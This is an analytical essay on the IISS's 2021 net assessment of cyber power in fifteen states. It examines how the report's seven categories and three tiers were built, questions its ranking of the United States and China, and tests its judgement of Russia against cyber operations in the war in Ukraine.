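# Marcus Willett and the 2021 IISS report "Cyber Capabilities and National Power: A Net Assessment"

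## How the report defined and graded cyber power

*Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) is a 174-page comparison of fifteen states by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. The institute published it on 28 June 2021, after two years of study. Its researchers judged each state in seven categories, from written strategy to the ability to attack, and then sorted the states into three tiers. Only the United States reached Tier One. Seven states, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom, were placed in Tier Two, and the other seven in Tier Three. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the institute thought China was the state best placed to join the United States in Tier One.

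The report uses "cyber power" to mean the national power a state gains from its computer networks, digital industry, intelligence, defences and ability to attack, taken together, which is much broader than skill at hacking. Its subtitle, "A Net Assessment", is the term for a comparison of rivals that weighs each side's strengths against its weaknesses. A state with feared hackers can therefore still rank low, as North Korea does in Tier Three.

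### From a six-page article to fifteen country studies

The report's method began with Marcus Willett, who joined the IISS as a senior adviser in 2018. His first job there was to develop a way of measuring cyber power that would help governments make decisions. He had joined Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the UK's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, in 1985 and stayed for 33 years. He was its first Director of Cyber, from 2008 to 2011, and helped design the UK's first national cyber security strategy, according to Cnam's *Marcus Willett*, a short profile from a French higher-education institution. He later set up and led a major national cyber programme.

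The institute was already interested in the problem. Nigel Inkster, another of its advisers, wrote "Measuring Military Cyber Power" for the IISS journal *Survival* in 2017, and made the case to a wider public in the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to measure military cyber power* (2018). Inkster began with the Cold War, when deterrence came to depend on each side knowing roughly what the other could do. Cyber capabilities are harder to assess because states keep them secret, and because civilian and military users are so entangled that it is often unclear what should count as military. Inkster wanted clear definitions so that analysts would compare like with like, and accepted that someone would have to judge how much civilian capabilities affect the balance of power.

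Willett's six-page article "Assessing Cyber Power" appeared in the first issue of *Survival* for 2019. According to the one-line summary in the contents list from the publisher, Routledge, measuring cyber power is the first step to understanding how dangerous it could be. Willett announced in the article that the IISS would develop a method for assessing states' cyber capabilities and their contribution to national power. The practical aim, according to Journals of India's *Report on cyber capability by International Institute for Strategic Studies* (2021), was to show governments which capabilities make the greatest difference.

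The institute held a public event on the project on 29 January 2020, when it still had the narrower name "Measuring Coercive Cyber Power". Willett spoke there about separating discriminate cyber capabilities from indiscriminate ones. The examples were Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment, and WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. Greg Austin, a senior fellow at the IISS, said in an interview the next day, republished by Strategic Study India (2020), that the researchers had finished thirteen country studies. He said the team wanted to know the economic, scientific, technological and organisational underpinnings of cyber power, a purpose that had little to do with coercion and was closer to the report's final title.

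An intermediate version of the method appeared in the 2020 edition of *The Military Balance*, the institute's annual survey of the world's armed forces. It listed six "enablers" of military cyber capability, which Nonproliferation eLearning's *Offence and Defence of Major Cyber Powers* reproduces. Five are nearly identical to categories in the 2021 report, and the sixth, "military capability for cyber coercion", became "offensive cyber capability". Intelligence was one of several indicators under strategy and command in 2020 and became a full category in the final report. This is probably the most important change, for reasons discussed below.

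IISS's *Cyber capabilities and national power* (2021) is best described as a team product that grew out of Willett's method, though it is hard to establish who wrote what. A catalogue entry lists only "Various Authors", and nothing in this record shows that Willett was the sole author. He wrote the founding article and was responsible for building the method. Austin, who headed the institute's programme on cyber power and future conflict according to Social Cyber's *Professor Greg Austin*, arrived after the project had begun and credited "a couple of very experienced professionals" with running it. He then spoke publicly for the finished study, and TRT World called him one of its authors. Franz-Stefan Gady, a research fellow on the same subjects, discussed the findings with Austin in *Measuring state cyber power*, an episode of the institute's podcast Sounds Strategic.

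### Why the institute did not use a score

The IISS assessed states by a method that it called broader and "principally qualitative", rather than by an index. Its researchers read government documents and other open sources, interviewed experts, and wrote a judgement on each state, according to the South China Morning Post's *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace*. The Belfer Center's *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, an example of the index approach, covers thirty states and uses 29 indicators of capability.

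Part of the reason is that cyber power extends beyond the armed forces. The institute's *Military Balance* counts what armed forces own, and a list of units, exercises and documents serves that purpose fairly well. But *Military cyber capabilities*, the institute's account of that counting method, acknowledges in its abstract that a full assessment of national cyber power has to include the civil sector and the whole of government. That includes telephone companies, universities and security start-ups, as well as how they work with the state, and there is no natural unit for adding these up.

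Statistics can also be misleading where they are plentiful. In the 2020 interview, Austin gave the example of the 2019 Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, which included seven technology and telecoms firms from Taiwan and two from the UK. He pointed out that the list reflects what companies sell, not the strategic value of what they do, and that "gross statistics" do not capture the part British firms have in developing many other countries' systems.

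The report's own measures of British research in artificial intelligence (AI) also conflicted. British universities were roughly level with Chinese ones in contributions to two leading AI conferences in 2020, but the UK was not in the top twenty for the number of papers on AI in health over forty years. An index has to pick one of these measures or average them. The IISS researchers included both and noted that a state can lead in one part of such a wide field and be weak in another.

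This approach involves no calculation, so nobody outside the institute can recalculate the results. Readers have to go through the evidence for each country and decide whether it supports the verdict. How well that works depends a lot on the category.

### The seven categories

The chapter on the United Kingdom in IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* illustrates what the researchers looked for under each heading and what they could find.

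*Strategy and doctrine* is the easiest to document. It concerns whether a government has decided what it wants from cyberspace, whether it has funded those aims, and how its armed forces intend to use the domain. For Britain, the researchers had national strategies from 2009, 2011 and 2016, a plan that doubled investment to £1.9 billion over five years, and annual public audits of the spending, but the central British military doctrine on cyber is classified. Strategy papers are also evidence of intent rather than results. The British government justified the extra money in 2016 by admitting that its earlier commitments had not kept pace with the threat.

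Under *governance, command and control*, the researchers examined ministers' responsibilities, the division of labour between civilian agencies and the military, and the chain of command for defensive and offensive cyber operations. Governments publish much of this. In the UK, for example, the National Cyber Force (NCF), made public in 2020, combines the offensive cyber work of GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and the Secret Intelligence Service, the overseas spying agency. Its commander reports to one superior at GCHQ and another in the armed forces. The researchers expected this arrangement to make the UK more agile and efficient. They may have been right, but the NCF was only a few months old and had no public record to check this against.

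*Core cyber-intelligence capability* is a state's ability to collect, assess and use intelligence from and about cyberspace. The 2020 list lacked this category, and Austin's interview gives the reason for including it. An attacker has to know the target's systems, where they are vulnerable, and whether the vulnerability still exists on the day of the attack. Somebody who studied Iran's nuclear centrifuges in 2006 and returned with an attack package in 2009 might find that the software settings had changed. A state therefore has to collect intelligence almost daily, or it cannot rely on its cyber weapons. This means the seven categories are not independent. Poor intelligence weakens both offence and defence, since a government that cannot see who is in its networks will struggle to get them out.

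It is also the category where outsiders can see least. For the UK, the researchers relied on outward signs such as its record of detecting attacks, naming the culprits and disrupting terrorist activity. They also used reports by parliamentary committees and hints in the secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked in 2013. They took into account what Britain gains from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They thought it "safe to assume" that the UK had kept a world-leading codebreaking capability. That may well be right, but it is an inference, and much of the material behind it was about eight years old.

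*Cyber empowerment and dependence* is hard to grade because the data are plentiful but point both ways. The heading covers how far a state's economy, society and armed forces gain from digital technology, and how exposed that leaves them. The British evidence includes internet use above 90%, a digital economy worth just over 55% of GDP in 2018, the number of AI companies, the supply of skilled workers, the ownership of telephone exchanges, the nationality of the firms that make the equipment, and 88 landing points for undersea cables. Nearly every item can count as both a strength and a weakness. The digital economy, for example, is a source of wealth, but it is also the share of the economy that an attack on the networks could reach. A net assessment has to weigh the gains against the risks, but it isn't obvious what a "world-leading strength" would be under a heading half of which is about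 exposure. Austin told the South China Morning Post that the main reason for American superiority was the relative standing of the US and Chinese digital economies, which suggests that the gains counted for more than the risks.

*Cyber security and resilience* is about protecting networks and recovering when protection fails. The researchers looked at national agencies, alert systems, exercises with industry and plans for critical sectors such as energy and finance. They also used indices, such as the International Telecommunication Union's index for 2018, which ranked the UK first of 175 countries. Some of the evidence is about outcomes, which is rare in this field. For example, the UK's share of the world's phishing attacks (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) fell from 5.3% to 2.2% between 2016 and 2018. Other figures are ambiguous. Almost half of British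 businesses reported a breach in the twelve months before a 2020 survey, but such a figure can rise either because attackers succeed more often or because companies detect more breaches.

The category *global leadership in cyberspace affairs* mostly covers diplomacy, including membership of the United Nations expert group on cyberspace, proposals for norms of state behaviour, alliances, and help to poorer countries. Britain has run programmes to improve cyber security in more than 80 countries, and together with the Netherlands it pushed through a European Union sanctions regime against hackers in 2019. Such activity is easy to document, but influence is harder to establish, since a state may sit on many committees and change little. The categories also overlap. A country that builds and exports network equipment helps to shape the physical internet, which is arguably a stronger form of leadership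 than any resolution, but the British chapter covers this under empowerment and dependence.

The last category, *offensive cyber capability*, is the ability to disrupt, damage or influence an adversary through computer networks, and it excludes spying. The definition includes influence because Austin counted information warfare, meaning the psychological effects a state delivers through cyberspace, as well as attacks on the systems themselves. Spying has a different purpose from attacking but uses some of the same techniques, and the British chapter treats hacking for access as a vital part of effective offence.

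The researchers called the evidence on actual British capability "understandably scant". They had ministers' statements, published doctrine, the Snowden documents, and the fact that by 2018 only the UK, the United States and Australia had publicly acknowledged using such capabilities. They concluded that this evidence "seems to back" the British government's claim to be a world leader. The wording is appropriately cautious, but the judgement starts from a claim by the government being assessed. For states that admit nothing, analysts have to rely on disclosures by victims and rival governments, so the kinds of evidence available for two countries in this category may hardly overlap.

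### Fifteen states in three tiers

The institute chose its fifteen states in four groups, which reflect their relations with the Five Eyes and their stage of development. New Zealand is the only member of the alliance not in the study. C4ISRNET's *Who can match the US as a cyber superpower* (2021) reported the placements below on the day the study was published.

| Group | Tier One | Tier Two | Tier Three |
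|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Five Eyes | United States | Australia, Canada, United Kingdom | |
| Cyber-capable allies of the Five Eyes | | France, Israel | Japan |
| States that the Five Eyes and their allies view as cyber threats | | China, Russia | Iran, North Korea |
| States at earlier stages of cyber-power development | | | India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam |

The third row shows that the threat a country poses is a poor guide to its rank, which Austin said in 2020 had surprised him. He found that Iran and North Korea, which get the headlines, carry out their highly damaging attacks only every couple of years, and he called both countries "bit-players".

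The IISS printed its criteria for the three tiers on the report's back cover. Tier One states must have "world-leading strengths across all the categories". Tier Two states have such strengths in some categories. Tier Three states have "strengths or potential strengths" in some areas but "significant weaknesses" in others.

A state must be world-leading in all seven categories to reach Tier One, so falling short in one keeps it out, however strong it is in the others. If each category gets a simple yes or no for "world-leading", there are 2⁷ = 128 possible results. Only one of them, seven yeses, earns Tier One. Another has no yeses. The remaining 126 have at least one yes and at least one no, and all of them meet Tier Two's test of being world-leading in "some" categories, if "some" means one or more.

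Tier Two is therefore very broad, since it includes both states that lead the world in six categories and states that lead in only one. A state could move from one to six without changing tier, but a Tier One state that lost its lead in a single category would drop to Tier Two. The tier label doesn't show how far apart two Tier Two states are, or how close either is to the United States. Readers have to go to the country chapters for that.

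The boundary between Tier Two and Tier Three has a different fault, which is that the two descriptions can both be true of the same state. One test is about the presence of a world-leading strength. The other is about strengths, or merely potential ones, that come with significant weaknesses. A country with one brilliant category and one dreadful category passes both. (There is a gap as well. A country that is decent at everything, with no world-leading strength and no significant weakness, fits neither description.)

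According to the South China Morning Post's summary, Japan has a world-class high-tech industry but limited cyber security and a constitution that rules out offensive capabilities. The institute put Japan in Tier Three, though well placed to move up. It put China in Tier Two, although it thought China's defences were relatively weak. These placements are consistent if any world-leading strength lifts a state into Tier Two whatever its weaknesses, and if Japan's industry, though impressive, did not amount to world leadership in a whole category. That reading is reasonable, but the published wording doesn't require it and sets no threshold for "world-leading".

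A second volume later applied the same method to ten more states and put none of them in Tier One. Its treatment of Estonia and Singapore is hard to reconcile with a strict category-by-category count. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*, the institute found exemplary practice in cyber security and resilience in both countries but did not regard either as a world leader, because their intelligence capabilities were modest and they lacked a home-grown digital industry and the people to staff it. Under a strict count, modest intelligence capabilities should not affect the mark for resilience. Either exemplary practice falls short of world-leading, or the researchers were weighing each country as a whole and using the tier descriptions as a guide.

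## The United States alone in the first tier, and China in the second

To be placed in Tier One, the United States had to lead the world in all seven categories. The evidence that it did is good for industry and intelligence, but weaker for attack, where most of the record is secret, and for defence, where its public record in the months before publication was poor.

### The American case

The extracts in Breaking Defense's *US 'Retains Clear Superiority' In Cyber; China Rising* trace the American position to the pursuit of dominance in cyberspace, a strategic goal since the mid-1990s. That goal gave American agencies and companies a long start over China, whose leader, Xi Jinping, announced a comparable aim only in February 2014. The researchers called the United States the only country with a heavy global presence in both civil and military uses of cyberspace.

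The strongest argument for placing the United States alone in the first tier is its digital industry. The researchers found that it had "a clear superiority over all other countries" in benefiting from digital technology, though not a monopoly. They also singled out an "unrivalled" partnership between business, government and universities, according to TRT World's *Which country is the world's leading cyber power?* (2021). This lead strengthens the United States in other categories too, since American firms can detect state cyberattacks and work out who was behind them.

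How to measure such a lead is less clear. In testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, DeSombre (2022) criticised the institute for using semiconductor sales as an indicator, arguing that manufacturing matters more for a secure supply. The objection is fair, and it counts against the United States as well as China, because many American companies design chips but have them made in Taiwan.

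The institute cited the Five Eyes alliance and American expertise in cryptography as US strengths in intelligence, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China's cyber power at least 10 years behind the US* (2021). The alliance probably helps the United States in two categories, because it supplies intelligence and gives Washington diplomatic partners. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have no comparable alliance.

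The researchers were more tentative about offence. They thought American capability "probably more developed than that of any other country", but its full potential "largely undemonstrated". They also held that the United States stands apart for its "ability to employ a sophisticated, surgical [offensive] capability at scale", as quoted in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). A surgical attack hits its chosen target without spreading to others. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the researchers inferred the second from American intelligence and industry. That inference is reasonable, but there is no public record of surgical attacks at scale to test it. The institute added that law and politics constrain the United States more than they constrain its adversaries, so it may also use less of its capability.

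The top mark looks most doubtful in security and resilience. In December 2020 American officials discovered that Russia's foreign intelligence service had hijacked SolarWinds software to get into the Treasury and Commerce departments. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese group had exploited unknown flaws in its Exchange email software. That campaign compromised at least 30,000 victims in the United States. In May a Russian criminal group's ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages on the East Coast. "World-leading" is a relative term, so a country could be attacked more than any other and still have the best defences. But the category covers more than finding intruders after they have broken in.

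### China, strong abroad and exposed at home

The researchers wrote that China had risen from "relative electronics backwardness" in three decades. It now conducts large-scale operations abroad to steal intellectual property, gain political influence, spy on other states and prepare for disruption in a future conflict. They judged that China had probably developed effective offensive tools for combat, based on its doctrine and its repeated theft of sensitive data from American networks. This judgment, too, is partly an inference, because stealing data shows that a state can break into a network, but not that it can make a weapon fail at a chosen moment.

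At home, China has the world's most extensive system of digital surveillance and censorship. The institute considered this a formidable intelligence capability, but thought it also partly explained China's weaknesses. Officials who concentrate on "content security" (keeping subversive material off the internet) may pay less attention to the networks that carry it. The institute also called China's analysis of foreign intelligence "less mature" than that of the Five Eyes, and thought it was shaped by ideology and the Communist Party's political goals. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to establish, because they rarely see what Chinese analysts tell their leaders.

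Xi had reorganised China's cyber governance, taken personal charge of the main policy body and created the Cyberspace Administration of China. A military strategy in 2015 and a national cyber strategy in 2016 set out the ambition to compete. But policies to keep critical infrastructure running under attack were still at an early stage, and core defences remained weak. The institute cited China's reliance on American companies for core internet technology and its shortage of security professionals as evidence of this weakness.

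Austin (2020) had presented much of this evidence a year earlier in the *Survival* article *The Strategic Implications of China's Weak Cyber Defences*. China's security industry was worth about $6 billion in 2018, while IBM's security business alone may have earned $4 billion. Chinese firms put 1.78% of their investment into cyber security, compared with 4.78% in the United States. The International Telecommunication Union's index ranked China 27th in the world. Some of Austin's figures were more favourable to China. Phishing cases there fell by 72.5% from 2016 to 2017, though tampering with government web pages rose by 30% over the same period.

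The usual estimate is that China lacks about 1.4 million security professionals, and DeSombre put the American gap at 300,000 to 400,000. Relative to population, the two shortages are about the same, at roughly one missing professional per thousand people. China's shortage looks much worse relative to the number of professionals it already has. A report from the internet company Tencent, which Austin cites, put the supply at about 100,000 against an expected demand of 1.4 million in 2020, or enough to fill one job in fourteen.

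Austin also argued that in a war over Taiwan, large Chinese cyber strikes on American forces would invite retaliation against networks that China could not protect. He expected China's leaders to prefer subversion and political pressure, and to keep any fighting short. On this view, poor defence limits how far even a government with strong offensive capabilities dares to use them, which is a good reason to grade offence and defence together.

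Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, doubted the handicap was so large. Free Malaysia Today quotes him as saying that China and Russia need cyber security less urgently than open Western economies do, because criminal groups in Russia besiege the West and nothing similar happens in reverse. He is probably right about peacetime, but Austin's point was about war, when the attacker would be the American military rather than criminal groups.

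### Why China was still the best placed to rise

The institute called China the state "best placed to join the US in the first tier" because of its growing digital industry. China had a billion internet users, large platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and equipment cheap enough to appeal to developing countries. No other state in the second tier had as large a home market. "Best placed" ranks China above the other candidates but does not imply that it was close to joining.

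China would have to meet demanding conditions to join the first tier. According to the South China Morning Post, it would have to build a cyber-industrial complex on the American scale, with a more productive relationship between universities, industry and government, and "radically improve" education in the relevant subjects. It would then need to show that it could work in alliance with other capable states. This last condition has little to do with technology, so China could match American industry and repair its defences but still fall short because it had no partners.

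One of Austin's three arguments for the American lead was accumulated experience. The United States had been building its position since the mid-1990s, while China was trying to replace foreign technology it had come to depend on. Austin cited Xi's admission in 2018 that foreign corporations controlled all of China's core technologies.

Another concerned the kind of companies a country has. Alibaba and Tencent are enormous, but TRT World quotes Austin as saying that they work in "easy parts of the information economy", such as online shopping. Counting large technology firms would overstate the strength of a country whose biggest ones are retailers. This fits the warning about the Fortune Global 500 that he gave in his January 2020 interview with Ed Stacey, which the blog Strife published that April as *The Future of Cyber Warfare*.

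The third argument was about allies. Austin wrote in *Survival* that China had no military allies in cyberspace, whereas the United States led an alliance that no rival could match. He considered this China's most important disadvantage, and it is also the one that China can do least to fix by spending money.

### "At least a decade behind"

The most widely reported finding was that China lagged the United States by ten years. *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* (Beecroft, 2021) quotes the *Financial Times* headline as "China's cyber power at least a decade behind the U.S." Free Malaysia Today ran what appears to be the same story. DeMarche (2021) repeated the claim on Fox News, citing the *Financial Times*.

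According to a summary by Journals of India, the report forecast that American superiority in digital industry, helped by alliances, would last "for at least the next ten years". The institute expected this because the United States was still ahead in advanced technologies and in turning them into economic and military power, and because Washington and several allies had since 2018 restricted China's access to some Western technology, which could slow its development. The commission's chapter attributes a slightly broader forecast to the institute, that China would probably remain second for at least ten years.

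The report's ten-year figure refers to how long the US lead will last, not how large it is. A country two years behind can stay second for ten years if both sides progress at the same speed. Austin's quoted remarks don't give the size of the lead either; he said that China's progress since 2014 was "nowhere near enough to close the gap". The claim that China was ten years behind therefore seems to come from the headline.

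Other journalists took nearly the opposite message from the same study. AFP's *Authorities lag against fast-evolving cyberspace threats* (2021) reported that China was rapidly gaining ground and could soon be a major rival, and Breaking Defense expected China to become a highly capable peer competitor over the next decade. Both readings are compatible with China remaining second, though Breaking Defense's only barely is. The forecast also depended on how firmly the United States kept up its restrictions and how China responded. It runs to 2031, so only a little more than half of the forecast period has passed.

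### Beecroft's objection

Nick Beecroft, then a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought that the headline would make Western governments complacent. He distinguished between possessing a capability and achieving something with it, and compared this to boxing, where the fighters' heights and weights are only part of what decides a fight. He argued that a state also has to use its capability within a coherent strategy and gain more than it loses by doing so.

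The institute has a partial answer, because it looked beyond the quantity of data that China steals and criticized Chinese intelligence analysis, saying that China may get less value from the data than it could. Beecroft's test also raises a problem for the United States' rating, because if effects are what matter, a "largely undemonstrated" offensive capability shouldn't earn top marks so easily.

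He then argued that China is competing for something different. Western strategists usually treat cyberspace as a fifth domain of war, alongside land, sea, air and space. Chinese leaders see it as one part of a wider information space, and they want to control information. That means protecting the Communist Party's rule through surveillance of every citizen, bringing digital technology into the whole economy, and shaping the standards that govern the internet elsewhere. A comparison based on the American idea of cyber power could leave out China's success at these goals.

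An episode from 2019 shows what such control can look like abroad. Harding and colleagues' *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, which The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted, describes how the manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong. Chinese trolls posted 170,000 critical tweets, state media suspended broadcasts of the American basketball league, and the manager quickly apologised. How much the trolls contributed is unclear, because the league also stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

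The 2021 report described China's surveillance system and counted influence operations as part of offence. *Great Power Offensive Cyber Campaigns* (IISS, 2022) included a chapter on Chinese political campaigns abroad, which it dated back to 2012. Some weaknesses also matter whatever a government's goals are, since even a leadership that cares above all about domestic stability needs a reliable electricity supply.

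Beecroft's last premise was that China appears to collect much of its data and access for later use. His examples include the Exchange intrusions, the 2015 theft of sensitive data on millions of people connected to the US government, and the theft of secrets about the F-35 fighter. Nobody could know in 2021 how valuable the data and access would eventually be. He concluded that a snapshot of Chinese cyber power is misleading, and that its effects would emerge only over at least the next decade.

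The report is weakest on the future value of stolen secrets, which it barely discusses. It based its ten-year forecast on industry and access to technology instead. But a thief doesn't always gain by waiting. Access to a network can disappear with the next software update, whereas personal records and aircraft designs keep their value for much longer. Beecroft showed that the snapshot was incomplete, but not that it ranked China too low.

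### What later evidence changes

Most of the information published since 2021 concerns Chinese offence, and it makes China look stronger. The commission concluded in 2022 that Chinese operations had become stealthier and more agile. Security firms' reports suggested that between 2012 and 2021 China exploited more "zero-days", flaws that attackers use before the maker knows about them, than any other country. Rules that China introduced in 2021 help maintain the supply by requiring companies and researchers to report any flaw they discover to a government ministry within two days, which can give the intelligence services time to use it before it is fixed.

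DeSombre went further and told the commission that China was already a peer whose offensive capabilities "rival or exceed" those of the United States. She argued that analysts underrate China because many of its methods are crude, and that they should judge operations by whether they work. Her argument is convincing for espionage but less so for wartime attacks, which may have to disable a particular system at a particular hour. She acknowledged that nobody had yet attributed a major disruptive attack to China.

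The commission's numerical comparisons should also be read with caution. It reported that China had as many as 60,000 cyber personnel, ten times as many as the Cyber Mission Force of US Cyber Command. But the Chinese figure covers everyone who *could* support cyber warfare, while the American one covers a single force. The commission also wrote that China devotes a larger share of its personnel to offence than the United States does, citing 18.2% against 2.8%, but those are shares of units, which may differ greatly in size. The same chapter noted that the Chinese military had never used its cyber theories in war and had not integrated its reserves and militias effectively into exercises.

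The disclosures since 2023 are more serious. In late 2023 the US National Security Agency and private researchers renewed their warnings about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had entered water, power and port systems on the American mainland and in Guam. According to CSIS's *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, this access could let Beijing severely disrupt life around the bases from which American forces would deploy to a war in the Pacific. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cyber-security agency CISA said hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecoms companies and stolen customers' call records.

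Volt Typhoon casts doubt on Austin's 2020 argument that weak defences would make China avoid relying on strikes against American infrastructure, because China has at least prepared the option. The prediction could still hold in a crisis, since China may decide not to carry out the strikes, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

These intrusions are also evidence about American defences, which makes for a stronger objection to the ranking. Foreign hackers got into the systems that the resilience category is supposed to cover, and losing the lead in that category would be enough to put the United States in Tier Two. Perhaps no other country would have kept the same attackers out, in which case the United States could still lead, but "world-leading" would then be a rather modest standard.

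According to an April 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, the United States has some of the most advanced cyber capabilities in the world, but technical superiority does not guarantee an effective national strategy. The article focuses on the institutions responsible for defending the country, which policy discussions have tended to neglect. It supports the institute's high marks for American technology more than it supports top marks in all seven categories.

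None of this shows that China has fixed the weak defences that largely put it in the second tier. DeSombre did call China's defences "robust". Her evidence was that two Chinese security firms had published analyses of American operations, and that a Chinese contractor was using National Security Agency tools a year before they leaked, presumably after seeing them in an attack. Both are signs of skill at detection, but the firms' analyses drew heavily on leaked material, and China could catch some intruders and still miss many others.

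The commission heard this testimony and still concluded that security in Chinese government and business remained weak. It cited an official Chinese report of a 57% rise in hacks of government websites between 2019 and 2020, and noted that China had less than 7% of the global security industry in 2019. It also described Beijing's attempt to reduce dependence on foreign technology through a May 2022 order that central agencies and state-backed companies replace foreign-branded computers within two years. The order would probably cover at least 50 million machines in central government alone. Replacing them would weaken one of the institute's main reasons for rating China lower, though Chinese computers would be just as vulnerable if their software were badly written.

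## Russia and the United Kingdom in the second tier

Russia and the United Kingdom shared the second tier with China, and both had strong records in offensive cyber operations. The institute thought that weak defences and a small digital economy held Russia back. Britain's main problem was its size. It had less money and fewer specialists than the leaders, and it depended on foreign firms for much of its network equipment. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine eight months after the report came out, which gave the institute's rating of Russia a rare practical test.

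### What the institute found about Russia

Russia had been attacking Ukrainian networks for years. According to SecurityWeek's *Russia, Ukraine and the Danger of a Global Cyberwar* (2022), Russian hackers got into three electricity companies in December 2015, opened breakers at about thirty substations and cut power to more than 200,000 customers. In June 2017 they hijacked the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program to deliver NotPetya, computer-wiping malware that spread around the world.

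The IISS researchers saw "increasing levels of technical sophistication" in Russia's campaigns, as Breaking Defense quotes them, but thought Russia had apparently not prioritised the "top-end surgical cyber capabilities needed for high-intensity warfare". NotPetya, for example, was enormously destructive, but a commander couldn't use it to switch off one air-defence network at a chosen hour and leave everything else running.

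Russia was trying to strengthen its weak cyber security through regulation, a domestic technology industry and a "sovereign internet", a national network that the state could cut off from the rest of the world. The institute warned that these ambitions might be unrealistic for an economy of Russia's size, which Breaking Defense put between Australia's and South Korea's in 2020. In *Reassessing RuNet*, published two weeks after the report, Sherman (2021) also doubted that Russia could isolate its internet, mainly for technical reasons.

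According to the report, Russia needed to improve its cyber security substantially, win a larger share of the global digital market, and "probably" make further progress on its most sophisticated offensive military tools to reach Tier One. The "probably" applies only to the offensive tools, so the researchers were evidently surer about Russia's economy than about its weapons. That makes sense given how much of the evidence on weapons is secret.

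Russia's place in Tier Two is harder to explain. The tier required a world-leading strength in at least one category, and the doubts about Russia's surgical tools weaken the case for offence. Intelligence is the other candidate. TelecomTV, in *New report says China and Russia are not the cyber superpowers*, took the study to mean that Russia was a long way behind the United Kingdom as well as the United States and China. The institute did not rank states within a tier, though its list of Russian weaknesses does suggest that reading.

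The doubts about Russia's economic ambitions have held up fairly well. In *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power*, a study for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) found that isolation had made Russia more independent in some areas, such as software, but more dependent on Chinese hardware. Russia also lost many of its IT workers right after the invasion of Ukraine.

### Cyber operations in the invasion of Ukraine

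Many Western observers expected the war to open with a huge cyberattack that would black out Ukraine. Sherman notes that two weeks before the invasion, the scholars Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk predicted instead that cyber operations would bring Russia marginal gains at best. Willett told SecurityWeek just before the invasion that nobody knew how deeply Russian hackers had penetrated Ukraine's infrastructure, especially its electricity grid. He suspected that Russia would be "bending over backwards" to stop its attacks from spreading to NATO countries as NotPetya had.

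The attacks started before the full-scale invasion. On 15 February 2022 hackers flooded the websites of Ukraine's defence ministry and two banks with traffic. The British government later blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. On 23 February malware called HermeticWiper, which deletes a computer's data, struck a Ukrainian financial institution and Ukrainian government contractors in Latvia and Lithuania. A day later, as the invasion began, a cyberattack disrupted Ukrainian access to satellite internet from the company Viasat, and a second wiper hit a government network. On 2 March signs of Russian activity appeared in the network of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, the day before Russian forces attacked and took it.

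Russia's cyber campaign against Ukraine was serious, but it did not cause the expected blackout. Russia relied on wipers and data-gathering much more than on disrupting critical infrastructure, and its hackers and army coordinated poorly. Nothing on the scale of NotPetya spread to the rest of the world, so Willett was broadly right about international spillover.

SC Media reported that Russian attacks soon dropped to about one a week through October, and that the security firm Mandiant had tracked only one in the four months from June to September. The two figures differ too much for either to be taken as exact. They also mostly reflect destructive attacks, which victims notice, while spying is much harder to count. The Economist, in an extract on TechUkraine's *Lessons from Russia's cyber-war in Ukraine*, judged that intelligence-gathering and psychological warfare were probably the most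 important cyber activity on both sides.

### Russian failure or Ukrainian success?

Some analysts attribute the limited effect of Russian cyber attacks mainly to Ukraine's defence. CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine*, written in the first months of the war, called better-than-expected defence the primary reason. Ukraine had been learning from Russian attacks since 2014 and had help from friendly governments and companies that it had worked with before the invasion. Black (2023), in *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a paper for the IISS, also traced the success of Ukraine's defence to years of experience and investment.

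Others put more weight on Russia's own failings. Chatham House reports a broad consensus that Russia's cyber forces were unprepared for the war that developed. Some analysts think they knew as little about the invasion plans as the ground troops did. That would have been a severe handicap if Austin was right that attackers have to constantly update their knowledge of a target. Hackers who get their orders late can still flood websites and wipe computers they can already access, but they can't prepare a precise attack on a power grid in a few days.

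The way Russia organises its hackers probably made this worse. Its three main cyber agencies are the GRU, the domestic security service (FSB) and the foreign intelligence service (SVR), and Sherman describes their relations as more competitive than cooperative. In 2016 hackers linked to the GRU and the SVR both broke into the US Democratic National Committee, and it is unclear whether either group knew about the other. Russia tried to create a central cyber command in the 2010s but never launched a proper one. Gavin Wilde wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2022 that Russia's best offensive units belonged to agencies built for intelligence and subversion rather than for fighting alongside an army.

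Wilde argued in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that Russia had also picked the wrong targets. He borrowed two terms from 1960s American nuclear strategy. "Counterforce" strikes hit an enemy's armed forces, and "countervalue" strikes hit what its society depends on, such as power stations and banks. Russia concentrated its cyberattacks on countervalue targets, hoping to demoralise Ukrainians, but gained little.

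Another possibility is that cyberattacks were never going to matter much in this kind of war. Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke pointed out in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) that Russia was fighting for territory, which malware can't occupy. On this view, even a much better Russian cyber force would have changed little.

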